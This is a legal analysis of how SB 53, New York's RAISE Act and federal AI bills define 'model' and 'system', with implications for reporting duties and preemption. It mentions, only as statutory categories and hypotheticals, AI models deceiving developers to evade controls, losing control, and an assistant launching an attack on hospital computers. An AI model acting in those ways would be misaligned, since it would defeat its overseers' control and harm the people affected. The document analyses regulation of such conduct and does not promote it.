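Company A used 2×10^26 operations to train the network, so under SB 53 it is a frontier developer and, assuming it has enough revenue, a large one. Company B fine-tuned the finished network with a small fraction of that computing power. On the natural reading, it is not a frontier developer and has no duties as one, whatever its assistant does. Although the law classifies companies by who did the training, the meaning of "model" still matters to Company A because it determines what the company has to assess, report and protect.

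SB 53's definitions of a foundation model and an AI model come from different sources. In *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft AI laws, Miranda Bogen traces the definition of a foundation model to a paper by Stanford researchers, who coined the term for "any model that is trained on broad data" and that people can adapt to many tasks. The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act used much the same three criteria before California did. In those texts, "model" meant a trained network, but SB 53 defines an AI model in words originally written for AI systems.

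### How a definition of AI became a definition of a model

In early 2024, several California statutes mentioned artificial intelligence, but none defined it. Legislators had introduced 63 bills and resolutions containing the phrase in a single session, many with their own definitions. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill AB 2885 proposed a shared definition. *AB 2885* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that April, explains that Bauer-Kahan adapted the OECD's revised definition of an AI system.

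The changes were small. Bauer-Kahan left out the OECD's list of outputs (predictions, content, recommendations and decisions) and its reference to systems that adapt after deployment. The words "engineered or" seem to come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also defines an AI system. The committee welcomed these words because future AI might run on living tissue instead of silicon. It also proposed an amendment changing "infers" to "can … infer", so that being able to infer is enough.

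The same analysis lists seven things that are true of any "AI system" but uses "model" only for one part of a system, the algorithm that a machine-learning tool develops during training. The committee's staff therefore knew the difference. Newsom signed AB 2885 on September 28, 2024, according to the National Law Review's *California Seeks to Have Consistent Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The bill's final definition of "artificial intelligence" matches SB 53's definition of an "artificial intelligence model" word for word, so California law now describes the whole technology and one of its components in the same way.

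SB 53's predecessor, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, had made the same substitution. It would have imposed much stricter rules on the developers of the largest models, but Newsom vetoed it the day after signing AB 2885. The committee's April analysis lists SB 1047 among the bills that defined "artificial intelligence", with wording close to the OECD's and without "engineered or". By mid-June the bill included "engineered or", and the term it defined was "artificial intelligence model". Either Wiener changed the term in between or the committee had summarised the bill loosely.

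### Howard's objection

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who helped develop the practice of training a general language model and then fine-tuning it, noticed the problem that June. In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024), he argued that SB 1047 would cover almost none of the large models it was meant for.

Howard's argument begins with the base model, the network produced by the first and longest phase of training. A base model only predicts missing words. He argues that it does not infer how to generate outputs that can influence an environment, as the bill's definition required. Such influence begins when someone connects the network to other software and runs it. A fine-tuned model in a working product might meet the definition, but more than 99% of the computation usually goes into the base model, so the fine-tuning would fall far below the bill's compute threshold.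 The bill would then cover neither the base model, which is not a system, nor the product built from it.

Howard thought the definition was good and recommended applying it to systems. A "covered system" would be one whose models, including any merged or fine-tuned ones, together exceeded the compute threshold. Two days later he published a second essay, *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* (Howard, 2024). Committee staff had told him the wording came from AB 2885 and had shown him the texts behind it, all of which defined a system. The committee's April analysis suggests the staff were only partly right about the source, since SB 1047 already had most of the OECD's wording by then and may have taken little from AB 2885 beyond "engineered or". This does not affect Howard's main point, because the OECD was also defining a system.

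Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal of Howard's reading, and because of the veto, no court had to consider it. The question remains open under SB 53, which uses nearly the same definition. The reply below is an inference from the statute's wording and from documents about the two bills.

The strongest evidence that a bare network counts as a frontier model is in what SB 53 requires of developers. A large frontier developer must describe how it secures "unreleased model weights" against theft and tampering, and the law defines a model weight as a numerical parameter "in a frontier model" that training adjusts. Unreleased weights are often not yet part of any product, so if a bare network were not a frontier model, this duty would often have nothing to apply to. A company also becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, long before there is an interface. And to "deploy"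 a frontier model can mean to supply it for "combination with other software", which implies that a model is something people combine with software to make a product.

The text of SB 1047 also suggests that a network can be a model before it is built into a product. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the "model weights of an artificial intelligence model", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Its category of "covered model derivative" included a copy of a model combined with other software, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

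The word "can" in SB 53 also weakens Howard's argument. The test is whether a model can infer and whether its outputs can influence an environment, and Company A's base network can do both as soon as somebody runs it and reads the result. His point about fine-tuning is also weaker under SB 53, because the law adds a developer's fine-tuning to the original training run instead of measuring it alone.

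Some evidence supports Howard's view. The committee's analysis of AB 2885 explains that the definition of AI mentions physical or virtual environments because an AI "that floats in a vacuum" without affecting anything need not be covered. Weights on a disk fit that description fairly well. But the committee was explaining a general definition of artificial intelligence, and a court would probably hesitate to apply the remark to a law that specifically protects unreleased weights.

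The legislature's papers on SB 53 use "model" and "system" inconsistently. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls frontier models "the largest and most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems". Yet its examples are OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, which are all models. Overall, the evidence suggests that the legislature meant trained networks and borrowed a definition without adapting it.

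If so, Howard was right about where the words came from and probably wrong about their effect. The remaining problem, almost the reverse of the one he described, is that the definition read literally fits Company B's whole assistant at least as well as the network inside it, since the assistant is plainly a machine-based system that turns input into output. Bogen thinks SB 53 covers models such as GPT-4 but may leave out parts of the products built on them, including scaffolding, safety filters and the routers that choose which model answers a request. Her concern is the opposite of Howard's fear that SB 1047 would reach only systems, although the two bills define an AI model in almost identical terms.

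Her reading fits the rest of the statute better. But SB 53 does not specify where a model ends, and Company A could reasonably ask whether a filter on its own servers is part of its frontier model or one of the safeguards around it.

### Can anyone guarantee that a bare model is safe?

Howard also objected on the practical ground that "no one can ever reasonably guarantee the safety of a model" until it is part of a system. He called this a mathematical necessity and doubted that anyone in the technical community disagreed.

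His best example is Qwen 2, a Chinese language model whose answers about Taiwan and Xinjiang followed the government's line. Other developers fine-tuned it into a model called Dolphin, using about 0.03% of the original training time. Dolphin described Taiwan as a sovereign state with a disputed status, and it gave an account of the detention of Uyghurs, which Qwen 2 had dismissed as a lie. If so little training can reverse a model's behaviour, its original developer cannot promise how it will behave after release.

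That is good evidence against a guarantee but much weaker evidence against testing. If Company A's tests show that its bare network can write working attack code, that is a warning about every product that might use the network. Putting the network into a product doesn't make a guarantee possible either, because Company B can test its assistant on thousands of programming jobs and still not know what will happen on the next one.

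The premise therefore mattered most for a law like SB 1047, which made release depend on safety. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. SB 53 contains no such prohibition. It requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and then follow it. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* points out that neither state explicitly requires any particular test. Company A can therefore comply without guaranteeing that its model is safe.

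Howard acknowledged that his own proposal had a serious drawback. Companies that want to obey rules for systems would be restrained by them, but someone who downloads the weights to do harm would ignore them. He saw a choice between concentrating access in a few large companies and accepting that bad actors will have the same tools as everyone else, and he complained that no politician had openly addressed it.

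After the veto, Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024) used an analogy to support rules for systems. It argued that if a 1984 law had required chip makers to certify their chips as safe, it would have failed, because the same image sensor can go into a smartphone or a hidden camera. A reader replied that this analogy works only if AI never becomes more dangerous than computer chips. The reader argued that if AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, governments should control its components as they control fissile material, especially since companies cannot recall published weights.

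Both analogies describe part of Company B's assistant. The ability to find a security hole is in Company A's weights, so anyone who obtains the weights also gets that ability. The permission to run commands on a customer's servers comes from Company B. In his veto message, Newsom had objected that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments". A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power but requires far less of their developers.

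### Which duties reach the product

SB 53 places its duties on the model's developer, but several of them concern what happens after the model leaves the developer's hands.

To "deploy" a frontier model is to supply it to another person or company, who may use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Howard had criticised SB 1047 for using "deploy" and "release" without defining either. He suggested keeping "release" for handing over weights and code, and "deployment" for running a system that uses them. California's legislature used "deploy" for both, so Company A deploys its model when it gives Company B the weights, and would also deploy it by selling access through an API. In the EU, by contrast, a deployer is someone who uses an AI system.

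An exception covers supplying a model mainly so that the recipient can develop or evaluate it. An outside laboratory that tests the network for Company A would qualify. Company B probably would not, even though it fine-tunes the network, because its main purpose is to sell an assistant.

Company A must publish a transparency report before or at the time of deployment. Part of the report describes the model, such as the languages it supports and whether it produces text or images. Another part describes how people may use it, namely the intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions". As a large developer, Company A must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its published plan.

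The report comes closest to covering Company B's assistant in its statement of intended uses. Company A might write that the model is suitable for programming and that customers must not connect it to the controls of a power station. Company A would not have to list Company B's tools or publish Company B's system prompt, and the words "generally applicable" suggest that it could also leave out special terms in Company B's contract. Company B does not have to publish a report. Under the law, a developer can include the required information in a "system card or model card" instead of a separate document.

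Company A needs a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of the model. Suppose it gives its hosted model a web browser without changing the weights. If a frontier model is a trained network, the model has not changed, but if it is a machine-based system, adding the browser may well be a substantial modification. SB 53 does not settle the question, but it requires large developers to describe how they decide when a model has changed enough for new disclosures, so Company A can to some extent decide what counts as a substantial modification.

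The duty to report incidents goes furthest into the product. A "critical safety incident" can be any of four things:

- access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, without authorisation, if this results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a frontier model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

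Apart from the theft of weights, these events occur while a model is running, often in someone else's product. Company A must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

If a loss of control occurs inside Company B's assistant, Company A has to report it because the incident concerns Company A's frontier model. The 15 days begin only when Company A finds out, and SB 53 does not require Company B to tell it. Company B could report the incident voluntarily, as any member of the public may. Company A would be wise to make notification a condition of the licence, because the logs of the incident are likely to be on Company B's servers.

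### Harm "in combination with other software"

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's activities will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

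A network can attack something only through other software, so Company A has to consider systems to assess its model's risks. The legislature limited that responsibility by excluding from catastrophic risk any harm caused by a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The wording is awkward, since it is hard to see how a model could cause harm without contributing to it. The exclusion makes more sense if the combination caused the harm and the question is how much the model contributed.

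Suppose a programmer asks Company B's assistant to write a routine test and leaves the assistant running overnight. The network writes an ordinary test, but a fault in Company B's scaffolding causes it to run the test repeatedly against customers' live payment systems, destroying more than a billion dollars' worth of data. The exclusion should apply, because the damage came from the scaffolding and not from the network's code. The accident might not be a catastrophic risk anyway, because nobody carried out an attack.

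If the network, unsupervised, writes a program that breaks into hospital computers, and Company B's command-line tool launches it, the network has materially contributed to the attack in any ordinary sense, even though it could not have launched the program alone. Company A could not avoid responsibility by pointing to the tool.

In a harder, intermediate case, the assistant finds an old attack script among the customer's documents, copies it unchanged and runs it. The network's output triggers the attack, but a few lines of conventional software could have done the same. SB 53 does not define "materially contribute", so a court could reasonably decide either way. Company A would argue that its model added nothing of substance, and the state would answer that the attack would not have occurred without the model's output.

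The exclusion applies only to catastrophic risk, so it does not remove every incident from the reporting rules. A loss of control that injures one person is reportable whether or not it meets the definition of a catastrophic risk. The exclusion also does not shift any duty to Company B. In the payment example, the accident would fall outside SB 53, and the customers would have to rely on their contracts or general liability law.

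It is also evidence that a "frontier model" is narrower than the entire machine-based system. If the term covered the whole system, Company B's scaffolding and tools would be part of the model, and there would be little "other software" left for it to combine with.

### New York's two texts

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 on the condition that legislators amend it. She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with that of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise kept a few of New York's own provisions and took most of the rest from SB 53. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to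 the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The text that Hochul signed in December, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined artificial intelligence and an AI model separately. For artificial intelligence, it used the OECD's older wording, which Congress had put into federal law in 2021. It defined an AI model as "an information system or component of an information system" that implements AI technology and produces outputs from inputs. This closely follows President Biden's 2023 executive order, but the order mentioned only a component, and New York added the whole information system.

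That addition made the definition very broad. Company A's network was a model because it was a component, and Company B's assistant could also be one because it was an information system. The text openly blurred the distinction between model and system, but it clearly covered bare networks.

The amendment, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), repealed and replaced the article. The new article drops the separate definition of artificial intelligence and defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", the same words California uses. The earlier definition of a model expressly included components, which the new one does not mention.

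| | Text signed in December 2025 | Text as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | An information system or a component of one | An engineered or machine-based system |
| Frontier model | An AI model that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train | A foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train |
| Distilled models | Frontier models too, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing | No provision |
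| To deploy | To use a frontier model or make it available to others | To make it available to others |
| Combination with other software | Developers must test whether it could increase the risk of critical harm | Harm does not count if the model did not materially contribute |
| Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers may not deploy the model | No prohibition |

Under the December text, a large developer had to describe how it tested whether someone could misuse its model, modify it, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Company A would have had to consider assistants like Company B's before supplying the model. The amended act still requires a large developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk, but no longer lists combination with other software among the things to test. It now mentions such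 combinations in the definition of "deploy" and in the exclusion copied from California.

The amendment also removed the clause on distilled models, the smaller ones that developers train to imitate a large one. Suppose that Company A spent $6 million on computing to distil its network into a version for phones. Under the December text, the small network would have been a frontier model because it was distilled from the larger one, even though its own training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amended law kept only the compute threshold. The phone version is therefore probably not a frontier model in either state, unless a regulator counts the operations that went into the larger network. The European Commission would treat it as the same model as the original.

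The loss may be smaller than it appears. The December text placed its duties on a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. If Company B had distilled Company A's network for $6 million, it would have made a frontier model but had no duties, because it would not have been a large developer. The clause mainly affected companies already subject to the act because of their bigger models.

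Some of the provisions New York kept cover more of the product than California's law does. The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A network operates only when software runs it, so Company A's model would be operating in New York if Company B ran the assistant there, even if both companies did all their business elsewhere. Company A must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If the first sign of trouble is a complaint from one of Company B's customers, the 72 hours can start before Company A has finished investigating.

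New York's act also introduces a new ambiguity about who can be penalized. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. The penalty clause imposes $1,000 a day on "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without the required statement. The act defines a large frontier developer and a frontier model, but not a large frontier model. The better reading is that Company B, which operates Company A's network inside its assistant, does not owe the penalty, because only large frontier developers have to file. Read in isolation, though, the penalty clause could seem to cover Company B.

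Either state could still clarify what a model is. New York's act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules, and the office could use them to explain which components belong to a frontier model. California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027. Its mandate covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "artificial intelligence model", which the other three definitions depend on.

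## Federal bills: which object they regulate and which state laws they would displace

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, and its main proposals have the same trouble with the words "model" and "system" as the state laws. A Senate bill from 2025 regulates systems but identifies them by the computation used in training, which is a property of a model. A House bill from July 2026 regulates models but defines them by citing a statute that contains no such definition. Unlike state legislatures, Congress could also use the distinction to choose which state laws to displace, which lawyers call preemption. Some members want federal law to take over the regulation of models and leave products to the states, in which case the line between model and product would determine which state laws survive.

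### A system identified by its training

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control and deception of their operators. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a system. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, the day Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

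The bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool within the field of artificial intelligence". A system is "advanced" if it "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Because this definition makes a model one kind of system, Howard's argument that a bare network falls outside SB 1047 would not apply to this bill. Company A's network is an AI system, and it is an advanced one because it was trained using 2×10^26 operations.

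Company B's assistant is harder to classify. It is a program, so it is an AI system, but only the network inside it was trained. On a broad reading, a program "was trained using" 2×10^26 operations if its main component was. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only what was itself trained, so only the network can be the advanced system.

The wording gives the broad reading some support. People do not usually train "programs" or "tools", so those words add little to the definition of an advanced system if it covers only networks. The department may also ask a developer for "the interface engine or other implementation" of its system, besides the code, training data and weights. That phrase may be a slip for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained network, but either way it refers to more than the weights. The narrow reading is more practical, because thousands of companies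 may build products on one large network, and the department could hardly test every product.

Company B is probably a covered developer on both readings, because the bill covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce. On the broad reading, Company B designed and coded such a system. On the narrow reading, it modified Company A's network by fine-tuning it, though it could argue that so little training was not a substantial modification, a term the bill does not define. The reading would matter if Company B had left the weights alone and added only prompts, tools and an interface, because it would then be a covered developer on the broad reading but have no duties on the narrow one. Under SB 53, Company B is not a frontier developer whether or not it changed the weights.

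If the bill does cover Company B, the department can ask it for training data that only Company A has. A sensible official would ask Company A instead, but the bill does not divide the duties between the two companies.

The definition of "computing power" includes the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI. If the threshold used this full definition, a model could qualify partly because many people used it after release. The words "was trained using" should rule that out, but then much of the definition has no purpose.

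The bill also covers accidents at the product level. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system acting contrary to its instructions or beyond the scope its designers intended. The deletion of a customer's live database, which is too small to count as a systemic risk in the EU, could fit this definition. S. 2938 would not require Company B to report the deletion, but the department could test how likely it was.

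S. 2938 has no preemption clause, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act would still apply unless they conflicted with it. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. The AGORA policy database's entry, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), still listed it as a proposal in February 2026.

### An "artificial intelligence model" without a definition

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. The bill borrows SB 53's chain of definitions and compute threshold.

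Frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents. Those with revenues above $50 million that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual outside audit. Companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to let a licensed verification organisation judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. As under SB 53, Company B would have no duties as a frontier developer.

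The bill's chain of definitions begins in section 2(3), which gives "AI", "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence model" "the meaning given such terms" in 15 U.S.C. 9401. That statute defines artificial intelligence but not an artificial intelligence model, so every later term in the chain depends on a definition that does not exist.

A court could read "model" in its ordinary sense, as a trained network. It could also assume that Congress wanted all three terms to share the statute's one definition, in which case a model would be a machine-based system, as in California. Or it could rely on the statute's own use of "model" for something that a system abstracts from its perceptions, which has little to do with a network that a company trains and sells.

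The ordinary meaning fits the rest of the bill best. Like SB 53's, its definitions of model weights and deployment presuppose a network. So does the rule that an emergency order against a model also covers versions made by changing its weights, for example by fine-tuning it, merging it with another network or pruning it (removing less useful parameters). Company A would therefore have trouble using the gap to escape its duties, but the gap would still be likely to cause litigation. The bill gives the Commerce Department no express power to fill it. The department may only raise the thresholds and set criteria for modifications.

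### Two meanings of "substantial modification"

Section 2(20) defines a "substantial modification" as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing weights and "adding a new feature", any of which Company A could do without training anything.

Section 2(12), which sets the compute threshold, also uses the phrase "substantial modification" for training. A developer must count the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". The word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are substantial modifications, but under section 2(20) they are not, because they change the weights rather than how anyone deploys them.

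Suppose Company A connects its hosted model to a web browser. Because this is a new feature, the company must publish a new report if the change calls for a fresh risk assessment. Section 2(12) would then require Company A to add the computing used for this modification to its training total, even though no training took place.

Suppose Company A spends three more months on reinforcement learning, which makes the model much better at finding security holes, and sells it through the same API with the same features. Section 2(12) counts every operation in that training. But Company A still deploys the model in the same way, so there may be no substantial modification under section 2(20) and no new report on that ground. The government would have to argue that the retrained network is a "new" frontier model, which also triggers a report. The definition of substantial modification therefore handles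 this change worse than the one in the previous example, even though this change matters more for safety.

Sections 2(12) and 2(20) are also circular. Section 2(20) applies only to a frontier model, but section 2(12) concerns changes to "a preceding foundation model", which may not yet have reached 10^26 operations. A developer would have to know whether it already had a frontier model before it could work out which operations counted towards making it one. Section 5 uses the phrase for changes to a developer's "model, system, or operations", which is broader than in either section.

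A court would probably read the phrase in section 2(12) in its everyday sense, which would keep the threshold workable. The problem with the reporting duty is harder to solve. The Commerce Department must issue criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days, but they have to stay within the definition in section 2(20), and retraining does not fit that definition well. One advantage of the definition over SB 53 is that it makes clear that a new tool can require a new report even if the weights stay the same.

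### From a general moratorium to a ban on regulating "development"

The distinction between models and systems mattered little in the first big proposal to displace state AI laws, a ten-year moratorium that the House put into a budget bill in 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with exceptions such as laws that make it easier to use AI. Because it covered both models and systems, a state could not have saved a law by arguing that the law regulated a product and not the model inside.

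Supporters of preemption often cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent, but the Center for American Progress (2025) pointed out that this law displaced state taxes narrowly and clearly. The moratorium's supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Obernolte had supported the moratorium. On June 4, 2026, he and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal duties for frontier developers with a narrower ban on state laws. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. As quoted in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), it defines development as what a developer does with a model "prior to its deployment", including setting the aims of training, training or fine-tuning the model, and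 deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. The ban would not affect laws of general applicability or laws on activities after deployment, such as offering or using AI products.

The draft thus divides authority by an object, the model, and a point in time, its deployment. This division is clear for most of the running example. Only the federal government may regulate Company A's training, and a state may regulate how Company B sells and operates the assistant. It is less clear for Company B's fine-tuning, which happens after Company A has supplied the network but before anyone can buy the assistant. The state may regulate the fine-tuning if the resulting network is still Company A's model, which has already been deployed, but not if it is a new model that Company B is developing.

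### Three state laws under the June draft

The draft would displace most of SB 53, because the law's main duties concern how developers assess risks and decide whether to release a model. The exception for laws of general applicability would not protect it either, because SB 53 imposes requirements specifically on AI companies, as the research institute LawAI observes. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws the draft would "federalize", along with New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. California could perhaps defend the duty to report a loss of control. A loss of control inside Company B's assistant happens after deployment, so the duty to report it arguably regulates something other than development.

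A state law that requires chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine would remain in force because it governs how a company offers a product. Company B could comply by adding a sentence to its interface. The Future of Privacy Forum also thinks such laws would be easier to preserve than others.

The draft would preempt a state law that requires changes to training before release. A state that ordered developers to remove certain material from their training data, or to train models to refuse certain requests, would be regulating acts that the draft's definition explicitly lists.

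Laws that address the product but in practice affect training are the difficult cases. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law doesn't mention training, but a company may be able to comply only through training. Bullock expects courts to look at what such a law does as well as how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. California argued that it was regulating sales, but the Court held that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses."

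Bullock argues by analogy that the draft would probably displace any law that "can realistically be complied with only by altering development practices", though he does not treat the point as settled. No existing statute uses "specifically regulating" as its preemption test. The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which courts read very broadly, and wider than "expressly regulates", the test in the federal spam law, which depends on what a state law regulates on its face.

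Under this approach, the draft would almost certainly displace parts of a Texas law that forbid developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office had said that laws on such material would survive, but it meant laws that apply generally, and the Texas provision applies only to AI. Bullock is less sure that the draft would displace child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's.

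A functional test would also make the scope of state power depend on engineering. A state law against chatbots encouraging self-harm would survive if an output filter could reliably stop them, because a company could comply after deployment, but the law might be displaced if only retraining worked. States would therefore have the least power over the harms that are hardest for product makers to fix.

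Even the sponsors did not classify state laws strictly by when a duty applies. Trahan's office expected the draft to displace part of California's SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark images, audio and video. A watermark goes onto an output, after training, even if the model itself adds it. The office's other example, AB 2013, is a simpler case because it requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

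### The sponsors' case and the objections

The sponsors want one national standard for how companies develop models. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, argued that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would help China and do little for consumers (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft's stated purpose was to let the federal government set up its own testing and oversight frameworks, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan's office presented the three-year limit as a way to force Congress to return to the subject.

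The division makes practical sense because conflicting state rules on training would cost far more than conflicting rules on products. Company A trains its network once, at great expense, and cannot sensibly train another for each state, whereas Company B can show different notices to users in Texas and California. So far, however, the main state laws on frontier models are very similar.

The trade group CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Because the estimate covers state AI laws in general, it is of little use for judging the value of displacing only those on development.

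The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the division itself. Its *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that many protections for workers, children and artists can take effect only during training. The group says that a company that licenses a model cannot repair a bias in it, and that the evidence of discrimination may exist only in the developer's records.

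The argument about evidence is the stronger one. An employer who uses a biased hiring tool may not know what data went into it, and a state law requiring the developer to keep records of that data would regulate development. People could still sue under general civil rights law and seek whatever records existed, but the state could not ensure that there were any. The claim that all core safety work happens in development goes too far, because Company B can filter outputs, restrict tools and, since it has the weights, fine-tune the network again. ARI's argument could also backfire in court, because ARI describes rules against chatbots that encourage self-harm as "development-level requirements by definition", which is what a company would have to show to get such a rule struck down under Bullock's test.

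In a June 16 letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

Bullock supports federal rules for frontier models and considers the draft the best proposal so far, but he opposed it as written. He would consider it a reasonable exchange if it displaced only the three state frontier laws and replaced them with stronger federal versions. He worried mainly about future state laws, because the draft would have barred states from regulating development until 2029, while models became more capable and their risks more obvious.

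### The FRONTIER Act's own preemption clause

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and moved its frontier safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, with a different preemption clause. Section 9 of the act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers handle that risk, and incident reports to government. It does not use the draft's test of "development". According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the sponsors matched preemption to the functions the federal act would take over.

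The change produces some unexpected results for the same three state laws:

| State law | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Blocked | Mostly displaced | Mostly displaced, if "new" covers existing duties |
| Chatbot disclosure law | Blocked | Survives | Survives |
| Law requiring changes to training before release | Blocked | Displaced | Probably survives |

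SB 53's main duties fall within the three areas, although its whistleblower protections do not. It is unclear whether the clause would displace those duties, because the word "new" is ambiguous. California could not enforce its own versions if "new" means additional to the federal obligations, but SB 53 would remain in force if it means adopted after the federal act. The clause forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such laws, which suggests that the sponsors meant to cover existing laws too.

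Section 9 does not appear to block a state order to remove instructions for nerve agents from training data, because the order does not require a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. If so, California could tell Company A how to train its model but could not make the company publish how it tests the model for catastrophic risk. California would also struggle to check whether Company A had obeyed the order, because section 9 blocks the disclosures and audits that would show this.

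Company A's lawyers could argue that Congress meant to keep states out of training altogether. They would point to an exception in section 9 that preserves state laws on how deployers and users handle AI systems, provided the laws impose no substantive obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". But this is a condition on an exception, and a state needs the exception only if its law falls within the three areas. A separate exception protects laws on harms to minors, even if they affect training.

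Section 9 also covers more companies than the rest of the bill. An "artificial intelligence developer" is anyone who builds, designs, codes, produces, trains or owns an AI model, except a company that is "solely a deployer". Company B fine-tuned one network and trained another to detect malware, so it is probably a developer, though not a frontier developer.

For disclosures and audits this makes little difference, because the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier developers and their models. The clause on incident reports has no such limit and covers safety incidents "involving an AI model", including a "material failure of a safety mitigation". If California required makers of coding agents to report when an agent destroyed a customer's data, Company B could argue that section 9 protected it from that requirement. The federal act would not require Company B to report the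 incident either.

If Company B had used Company A's network unchanged and written its filter as a list of forbidden patterns, it would probably have been solely a deployer, and California could have required the report. A small amount of fine-tuning could therefore free a company from a state duty without imposing a federal one.

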